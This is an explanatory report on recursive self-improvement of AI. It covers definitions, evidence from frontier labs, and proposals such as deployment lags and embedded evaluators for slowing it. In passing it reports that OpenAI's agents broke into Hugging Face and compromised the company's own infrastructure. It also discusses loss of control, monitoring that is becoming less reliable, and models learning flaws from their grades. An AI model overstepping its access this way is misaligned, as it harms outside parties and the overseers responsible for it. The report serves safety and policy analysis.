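# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: what it means, the evidence for it, and whether restricting access to top models could slow it

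## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. In full RSI, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human direction, and the successor does the same. No published system does this. The companies that build the most capable models routinely practice a partial form, using their current models to write code, run tests and prepare data for the next ones.

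The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time nobody could build the machines it described. Now that models do research work, it has become a question for regulators too. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives several reasons for worry. Faster AI research would probably speed up the creation of risks more than efforts to reduce them, such as safety research or a company's own deliberation. A single system with bad goals could corrupt every system after it. Bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from mishaps with moderately capable models, and a lab a few months ahead of its rivals could greatly extend its lead. Ord thinks such dangers might justify restrictions, from careful monitoring to speed limits and enforced pauses. Whether any of these would work depends partly on which stages of model development the AI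 contributes to.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, one such lab, describes its own work in *When AI builds itself* (2026), which divides building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up machines and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean). Together, the two are usually called AI research and development, or simply AI research.

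The work starts with ideas, such as a different network design, a new source of data or a change in the training method. Nobody knows in advance which will work, and a lab cannot try each one at full size, so researchers test them on smaller models first. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. AI models now do much of the testing. They write the code, launch the runs and read the logs, usually as agents, meaning models that work in a loop with tools until they reach a stopping point. They are weaker at choosing which ideas to test. Anthropic reports this about its own model, Claude, and there is also outside evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a test of twelve frontier models on 1,099 research proposals with known reviewer scores. The models showed a pervasive bias towards optimism about whether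 the proposals were sound. That was the position in mid-2026, and this kind of judgement may well improve as other skills have.

Next comes pretraining. A large neural network learns to predict what follows in an enormous body of text and other data by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers. Computers have always done this part. People do the work around it, and AI can take over much of that work, such as filtering the data, writing some of it, speeding up the low-level programs that run on the chips, and tracing crashes. A common measure of what goes into a model is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts its growth at roughly tenfold a year. Each year, the computing that hardware provides per dollar grows by a factor of about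 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Of these, algorithmic efficiency is the one that AI research can raise without anyone building a new factory.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Genewein and colleagues note that the later training stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. This matters for RSI because a model can supply much of what reinforcement learning needs by writing the tasks, attempting them and grading the attempts. Grading is the weak point because a model trained on flawed grades learns the flaws in them.

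The lab then evaluates what the model can do and whether it is dangerous. Software tests and proof checkers automate some of this, and other models act as judges, but people decide whether the result is good enough.

At that point the lab starts using the model for its own work. This internal use normally comes before general release, when the model becomes available to any paying customer or to the public. Anthropic's chart of its programmers' output marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and the model's release as separate events. A lab can also keep using a model without selling it to anyone, or share it with only a few chosen organisations. The access gap is the difference in capability between the models a lab uses itself and those that outsiders can use. A model can start improving its successor as soon as the lab's researchers have access to it, whether or not the lab sells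 it.

Most proposals to slow RSI target this step or the experiments that feed into it. A deployment lag would make a lab wait a set time before using a finished model to improve future ones. A compute cap would limit the total computing power a lab may use for AI research. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee, could check whether the lab complies with such rules.

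### Good's argument

The classic argument that such a loop would run away comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could also design machines better than itself, and those machines would design better ones again. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would drop far behind.

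Nearly everything up to the second machine follows from the definition, but the argument also depends on the process repeating. Good gives no argument that it will, and Ord remarks that the repetition, from a first AI to a second to a third, is only implicit in the text. The ability to design a better machine also does not determine how much better that machine will be. Suppose that, on any chosen scale, the second machine is 10 percent more capable than the first, the third 5 percent more capable than the second, and the fourth 2.5 percent more capable than the third. If each gain continues to be half the previous one, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. If every gain stays at 10 percent, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the first machine. Good's premises are compatible with both outcomes. They also leave open how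 long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time and regards as pivotal.

The argument also depends on someone building a first ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the machine he described resembles current AI systems. It was a very large artificial neural network that was good with language and learned partly through reinforcement.

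Good wrote less about the years before that machine exists. He expected the best intellectual work in that period to come from people and computers in very close partnership, and their successes to attract money for further development. That is a fair description of AI research in 2026, but his argument does not cover it, because it starts from a machine that outdoes everybody at everything. The claim that a loop could start with models that are good at some research tasks and poor at others needs separate evidence.

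### One name, several processes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave an early and influential account of recursive self-improvement. His mailing-list post *Re: seed AI* defines a "seed AI" as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. In the default scenario of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), one such program improves itself, becomes superintelligent and develops extremely advanced technology, all in a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky considered such a takeoff both the most likely outcome and the prudent one to plan for. The program's makers have little role once the process has begun.

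Present models fit this picture poorly. Their abilities lie in weights set by training, which nobody edits the way a programmer edits source code. But an agent can rewrite its harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. *ReSI* (2026) describes a research agent called AIDE² that does this in rounds, with each rewrite that passes becoming the agent that the next round edits. *ReSI* also repeats a distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between self-modifying programs, which change their own code, and self-improving programs, which get better by a fixed method. For RSI, each version must be better than the last at improving the next.

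In its wider sense, the term covers more than a single program improving itself. Genewein and colleagues use RSI to mean AI helping with its own research and development, so that the improved systems help further. For them, "self" describes only the structure of this loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models a whole development system, made up of the models used for research and the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors. That is the natural unit if the thing that improves is a company that uses AI models. Ord's definition is the broadest. It includes cases where people still do almost all the work, where the AI builds a new system without changing its own files, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

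Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only for the extreme case, a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Its statement that "We are not there yet" is therefore consistent with RSI in Ord's wider sense having plainly begun. Many disputes over whether RSI has started come from this difference in definition. Using "RSI" for the wider sense and "full RSI" for the extreme case removes most of them.

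Researchers apply the label "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) freely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviewed 114 studies that ran some kind of improvement loop and reported an experiment on it. In 90 of them, the researchers called their own loop or system RSI. A high share is to be expected, because the search covered only papers with the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract. But to be included, a study needed only a loop in which an AI's output helps to propose and keep changes, some test of the result, and a claim of improvement. Readers can therefore learn very little from the label alone about what any of these systems achieved.

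One stricter usage, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), separates improving an artifact from improving the research process that produces it. Agents that make training more efficient improve an artifact, but the efficiency of the research process stays fixed. RSI applies the research process to itself. This distinction is a bit too sharp for a frontier lab, because faster training code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which indirectly speeds up research.

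### What improves, and who checks the result

Chen and colleagues try to bring order to all this with two questions. What does the system improve? And who validates the improvement? Their papers date from 2024 to 2026, and the answers to the question of what improves divide them like this:

| What the system improves | How it does so | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revises its answers, adapts its weights to a query, rewrites its harness | 393 |
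| Its weights, in a training phase | Learns from data, rewards or opponents that it generates | 340 |
| The evaluator | Builds better judges, tests and proof checkers | 318 |
| The research process | Proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, discovers algorithms | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of human involvement in validation. In the first, a person reviews each change, as a programmer does with AI-written code. In the second, a test or proof checker provides the signal automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Most of the survey's papers belong to the second degree, and closed loops are rare in every category.

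The survey mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external standard, from open-ended RSI, in which the system also rewrites that standard. Bounded self-refinement works well wherever a reliable check exists, as in programming and mathematics. Without one, it goes wrong in familiar ways. Chen and colleagues cite an influential 2024 finding that language models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Almost every newer system they looked at ties its self-criticism to an external signal. They judge that open-ended RSI is still limited in every respect that current evidence can measure.

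We learn less about the labs from these papers than their number suggests. Chen and colleagues concede that they can observe industrial practice only through what labs publish, which leaves out the most advanced work. Their main distinction also differs from the one between partial and full RSI. A lab could give a model the entire job of building its successor but still fix the tests that the successor must pass. That process would count as bounded, though many people would find it alarming. Chen and colleagues also say that none of the known theoretical limits applies to bounded improvement with humans setting the direction, which is arguably what frontier labs do now.

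A later roadmap, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), addresses a similar pair of questions. It distinguishes improvement within one task, lasting improvement of the system, and recursive self-improvement. If a model corrects its draft answer but doesn't retain the correction, later rounds can't build on it.

Genewein and colleagues describe three routes by which gains pass from one generation of AI to the next, modeled on human evolution. One route is code and design, which covers better network architectures, training algorithms and chips. They compare it to genes, but an AI can access its own design quickly and in fine detail.

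A second route is data. Anything a model produces that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked solution, can be used to train the next model. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved itself to a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go this way, without any change to its design. The third route is cooperation among many agents, which divide the labour and reinvest the resources this frees in further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because groups of agents today gain mostly from working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial.

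The data route deserves more attention than it usually gets. It can operate through ordinary use of a model, without any AI writing research code, so a rule limited to AI-written research code would not cover it.

### Four cases on one scale

A few concrete cases show how widely the things called RSI differ in autonomy, meaning how much of the job the AI does without people.

In the most limited form of recursive self-improvement, a model filters the data that its successor trains on. People decide what counts as good text, and the model applies their standard to more documents than any staff could read. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI already improves the data for next-generation models, since a model that spends more computing time on an answer produces better training material.

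In AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. It found faster code for multiplying matrices (the basic operation of neural networks), better scheduling for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips, and Google used these discoveries in its own AI infrastructure. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. It needs an automatic evaluator, so it suits problems where the quality of a solution can be measured numerically.

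A-Evolve-Training comes next on the scale, and Chen and colleagues consider it the closest published system to full RSI. It ran all the post-training (the training that follows pretraining) of a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to data and method, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came eighth of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

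The system's response to a faulty metric was more striking than its score. It detected that its internal measure of progress was reaching record highs while the external score stayed flat, and from then on it treated a high internal reading as evidence against a candidate. People usually make this kind of judgement. However, people had still set the objective and the range of options, and a strong leaderboard entry does not show that the model the system trained would run the next campaign any better.

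In full RSI, the far end of the range, a model chooses the research directions, does the research, trains its successor, decides that the successor is good enough and hands over to it. A-Evolve-Training does not include pretraining at frontier scale or choosing what to aim for. The second gap looks harder to judge from outside, because there is no automatic test for whether a research direction was worth taking.

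A case's place on this scale is a poor guide to its effect. An ordinary tool that a lab's whole staff uses every day may speed up research more than an autonomous system that finishes eighth on a leaderboard.

### Share of the work, speed and feedback

People who say that AI is now improving itself may mean that AI does some of the work of AI research, that it speeds up AI progress, or that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish AI that assists research, improvement that reinforces itself, and research that becomes autonomous, and they warn that evidence for the first does not establish the other two.

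AI's share of the work is the easiest to show, because a lab can count the lines of code that its model wrote or the experiments that agents ran. But a large share may not speed up research much, because the steps that remain slow limit the overall pace. Suppose writing code takes up half the time of a research project, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project now takes 55 percent of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would run only twice as fast, because the other half, say waiting for experiments to finish, would take as long as before.

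Two measures therefore need separate names. *Uplift* is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. *Acceleration* is how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Uplift can be high while acceleration is low if experiment compute is the bottleneck, or if the extra work was not worth doing before. Acceleration can also have causes other than uplift. For example, a lab that buys many more chips will probably progress faster whether people or AI write its code.

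Feedback is a further step. If AI makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, this year and every year after, the gain is large and permanent, but it happens only once and does not lead to runaway progress. For the speed-up to feed on itself, better models must speed up research further, by enough to outweigh its growing difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives the quantities involved: how much of a gain in capability feeds back into research productivity, how long that takes, and how fast progress gets harder near the frontier.

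Neither feedback nor autonomy implies the other. A lab could have strong feedback even if people made every important decision, and a fully autonomous system could stop improving after a few rounds.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses money to illustrate the difference between a one-time gain and exponential growth. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year, and he mistakenly believes he has discovered compound interest. His earnings have risen only once, by half a percent. To get exponential growth, he must keep reinvesting the payments, including those he earns from earlier reinvestments. Yudkowsky puts a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) that optimises its own code in the same class, because it speeds itself up once and then can't improve itself further.

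Yudkowsky also proposes a test of a commenter's argument that progress in computing was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. The test is to give Intel's engineers machines from ten years in the past or ten years in the future, and see how much the eighteen-month doubling time for computing power changes. He guesses that it would become nineteen or seventeen months, which would mean hardly any feedback. He then imagines that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them work sixty-four times as fast. In 2008 he called this scenario wildly unrealistic. AI agents that do research do make part of a lab's research staff into software, though they are not the simulated people he had in mind.

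In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky explained that he meant to compare two versions of a system, not to label a single system recursive or not. He asked whether much more or much less computing power would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating him, objected that this comparison has no threshold for when an effect stops being "fractional" and becomes "tremendous". The objection still stands, since the comparison yields a number but doesn't show how large that number must be for an explosion to begin. The test is still a good way to find out how strongly research depends on its own products. It also applies to a frontier lab, where the question is how much the pace of progress would change if researchers had next year's model today or had to work with last year's.

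Barring a lab from using its own best model would amount to half of this experiment. If the lab's pace of progress hardly changed, the rule would do the lab little harm and slow RSI little. If the pace dropped sharply, that would show that it depends heavily on the model in use. Showing that the speed-up is self-reinforcing would also require finding that the drop grows as the withheld models improve.

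## What the labs say about it

In late 2025 the leading labs described recursive self-improvement as a future development. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said that some form of it was under way. Models improved a great deal in that year, but the labs also began applying the term to more modest developments.

### Dates for an automated researcher

Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said in a livestream on 28 October 2025 that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. When a viewer asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would arrive, Altman called the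 term "hugely overloaded" and offered the March 2028 goal instead, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports. That was a reasonable substitute, because a missed deadline is easier to recognize than AGI, which a company can claim whenever it finds a convenient definition.

Another viewer asked about working with rival labs on safety. According to the transcript in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety research, and safety collaborations*, the answer was that the whole world might one day say "we really need to all carefully study this together" before entering a phase of recursive self-improvement.

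In December OpenAI opened a research blog on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The first post, *Hello World*, describes the company as researching how to safely develop and deploy "AI capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI)". At least one reader objected in the comments under *Announcing*, a forum notice about the blog, having assumed that the safety team's job included finding out whether this could be done safely at all. Someone replying for OpenAI agreed that if it could not, "we should not do it at all", and the company added a footnote to the post. The footnote calls the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and asks whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to RSI.

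That month, two researchers at Meta argued that labs should pursue "co-improvement" instead of self-improvement, which they call "fraught with danger" (Weston and Foerster, 2025). Labs would train models specifically to do AI research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment. The researchers expect this to be faster as well as safer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, discussed the loop at Davos in January 2026, in a session that the World Economic Forum published as a podcast. Amodei said he had always expected models that were good at coding and AI research to speed up the making of the next generation. He did not know how fast the loop would close, because AI cannot speed up some parts of it, such as chip manufacturing and the training run. He could imagine it taking a few years and found it very hard to see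 how it could take longer. Hassabis was more doubtful. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because a machine can verify the output. He thought one or two ingredients might be missing for the higher kind of creativity, coming up with the question or the theory in the first place. He said it remained to be seen whether the loop "that we're all working on" could close without a human in it.

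### From early signs to present fact

In February, OpenAI claimed that a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had helped to engineer itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI also said that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. In May, Hassabis told Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", by which he meant coding agents that make engineers much more productive. He said that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on the stronger kind, and that it carried risks.

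On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal legislation. It reports "early signs" of RSI in today's systems and describes RSI as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI". This description is broad enough to include any coding tool that saves a lab's programmers an hour a week.

Anthropic set a much higher one in *When AI builds itself*, also from June. It wrote that full autonomy was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The essay describes three possible futures.

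In one scenario Anthropic describes, the trend stalls because more compute and data may not produce good research judgement, or because the world may run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic would still expect large changes, with companies of 100 people doing the work of 1,000. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve.

In another possible future, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks this is probably where AI development is heading. Claude already writes so much code at the company that human review has become a bottleneck, and staff have more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

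In the last future, full RSI, computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms would set the pace of progress, and people would mostly oversee and verify. Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment here. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could grow more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

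In its case for the middle scenario, Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If Claude did nearly all of this work and people chose the direction, each person would oversee far more work than before, even if Claude never became a great scientist. This is a good argument for a faster pace, but a weaker one for the feedback implied by Anthropic's word "compounding".

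OpenAI published two pieces on the subject on 6 September. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern on time. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company relied on its own measurements, and the standard was lenient, since over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. It also reported "strong progress" towards the automated researcher planned for March 2028.

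The other publication was *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI. He expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, from systems that increasingly drive their own development. He said OpenAI is steering its research towards RSI, and even holding back from extra work on mathematics, because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. But he stressed that he did not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate the research.

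Later that month, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "starting to happen" across the industry, linking to Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's June essay as support. But Pachocki had written about an expectation, and the June essay had reserved the term for full RSI. Amodei used the term in the wider sense, which explains much of the apparent difference between his claim and the earlier ones. His new factual claim was that progress had sped up since the summer, which the evaluation group METR later examined at Anthropic's request.

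Google DeepMind's language about RSI changed with its leadership. In August, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become the unit's chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu described RSI as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains RSI as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which sounds much like what Hassabis had called "soft" in May. Ten days before the interview, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by a research scientist at the company, had listed RSI among four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Google DeepMind staff therefore now use "RSI" for both a current production method and a pathway to superintelligence.

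New companies have also formed around the idea. In January Richard Socher, the chief executive of the search company You.com, said he was launching a start-up to work on self-improving AI. "AI is code, and AI can code," he told Axios, whose article *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* cited a Bloomberg report that he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of around $4 billion. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes Dean's interest as scientific discovery associated with AI, although the company's name suggests RSI. Discovery Loop is working on self-improving AI only if the discoveries it pursues include better AI.

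### What they offer to do about it

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others, although a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks that a lab that stopped alone would mostly change who is in front. Under its conditions, the company doesn't have to slow down until a verification system exists, and it promised to help build one.

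In September, Amodei also committed Anthropic unconditionally to admitting embedded evaluators, from a group such as METR, to verify that it keeps its safety promises and to report incidents. His next two steps depend on other labs and governments. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to halt training. He said he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, so nobody could have used the extra time well. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In a second essay in November, he added, as an experiment, a short waiting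 period before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

OpenAI says it will slow or stop whenever it finds a risk unacceptable. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company found that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened its controls. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI". Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards that every lab must meet before it continues. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

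The June proposal is softer. OpenAI wrote that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, and it asked the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to develop ways to measure progress towards RSI. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to deploy.

Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body in July. Labs would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). For RSI, a check before launch comes late, because labs start using models internally before then. OpenAI's proposal addresses this better because it also includes periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use. By contrast, Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu,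 wrote in a memo to staff on taking over that Google DeepMind must operate "with absolute intention and velocity", as quoted by Axios.

### The charge of hype

Many people think this talk serves the companies' interests too well. In November the writer Eryk Salvaggio noted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress had come out in the same month as the company's planned stock-market debut, for which it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors do care about RSI. A press report, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*, quotes the lab's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, calling it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous spending.

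Some people suspect that big labs talk up the danger to win rules that only big labs can afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. OpenAI answers, in a statement on federal policy, that the rules should bind only the handful of rich laboratories building the most capable systems and should leave start-ups alone. If Congress wrote the rules that way, OpenAI would gain little protection from small competitors, but it would still get the single federal framework it has asked for, which would override state laws on the same risks.

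A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for data behind a claim, but the term RSI is so vague that it is hard to know what data would count. The programmer Simon Willison called 6 September "RSI day at OpenAI" and guessed that RSI was "their new AGI" (Willison, 2026). The comparison is fair, because Altman had dropped AGI as overloaded, and within a year RSI had taken on a similar range of meanings. Axios even used it for models that keep learning after training, which need not involve building a successor. If RSI means that AI speeds up AI development to any degree, hardly any finding could refute a claim of it, and if it means full autonomy, a lab can always say that it is not there yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's June proposal, listed metrics for RSI among the things the plan relies on that "do not yet exist". It is easier to hold OpenAI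 to its March 2028 goal, provided that someone else sets the test beforehand.

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He argues that models have improved most where an automatic test can stand in for human judgement. Agents that all come from the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, and he compares them, when left alone, to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He cites an experiment in which models tackled the research questions of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, without seeing the papers. The human researchers then graded the results. The models could build the experimental setup but did badly at the rest, and they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

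This is strong evidence that those models could not run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence against what the labs describe, because a lab's staff supply the direction and variety that the agents lack, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say that people still choose what to work on. Salvaggio is right that "self" is a poor word for a company with good tools, but such a company can still speed up if its tools help it make better ones.

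The best reply to the charge of hype is that the labs have published unflattering things about themselves and their models. Admissions of weakness are better evidence here than admissions of danger, since a product that sounds frightening also sounds powerful. Anthropic says its headline figure for code output almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also disclosed that when a researcher's next step had been a good one, its models suggested a better one only about 20 percent of the time. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models, reading their written-out reasoning, is becoming less reliable. The two-week halt to training is also evidence against hype, because halting training costs a lab money.

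Outsiders have checked some of this. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's pace of progress. But its independence has limits, because Anthropic commissioned the study of its own progress and, as Salvaggio points out, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. In January, a report by Georgetown University researchers, which Axios described, had already warned that policymakers depend too heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

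### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on anonymous interviews with 25 people, whose answers no press office edited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The sample is small and far from random; 182 people received invitations, and some of those who took part had published on the subject or were recommended by earlier participants. The interviews also predate the labs' 2026 statements.

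Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, such as teaching a model to tell a great idea from a mediocre one. Many in both groups expected choosing ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out.

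Lab researchers said that their colleagues discussed these scenarios regularly and that managers encouraged it. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab researchers attributed their confidence to watching progress up close and seeing earlier objections fail. Others pointed out that believers tend to join labs, and that labs answer to investors, who reward big promises. All of these explanations can be true at once, so lab researchers' confidence is some evidence for their view, but weaker evidence than it would be if labs hired at random.

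Field and colleagues give two figures that do not quite match on whether outsiders would get to use the strongest research models. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

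Those who expected secrecy mostly gave commercial reasons. Selling a model that does AI research would help competitors, and chips used to serve customers cannot run experiments. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Participants on the other side thought labs need revenue to keep raising money, and a start-up founder put that need at another $20 billion a year. Some also expected the government to step in if a lab tried to keep such a system to itself.

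A doctoral student described how a lab could satisfy both pressures by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to train cheaper models for sale. Customers would get steady improvements and the lab would get revenue, but anyone who judged the frontier by the products on sale would underestimate the access gap.

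## How much the labs' own researchers use AI

The most detailed figures on AI use inside frontier labs come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which collected the data themselves. Anthropic mostly reports what Claude produces and how it performs on tests, while OpenAI mostly reports how heavily its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed. These figures are fairly good evidence of how much of the work AI does. The evidence of how much more productive it makes researchers is weaker, because it depends largely on staff's estimates of their own speed.

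### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, which is cautious because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from automatic generators, not people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

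However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much useful work it does. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value.

Anthropic's other figure for code is output per engineer. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. (Elsewhere in the same essay Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which doesn't quite match, since output was already rising in 2025.)

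Verbose code inflates a line count, and the evidence about the code's quality is mostly staff opinion. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but not all staff agree. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged those sessions, and automatic verdicts on code can be generous. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of informal research updates, that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic's merged code has at least passed the company's own review, although Claude now does part of the reviewing.

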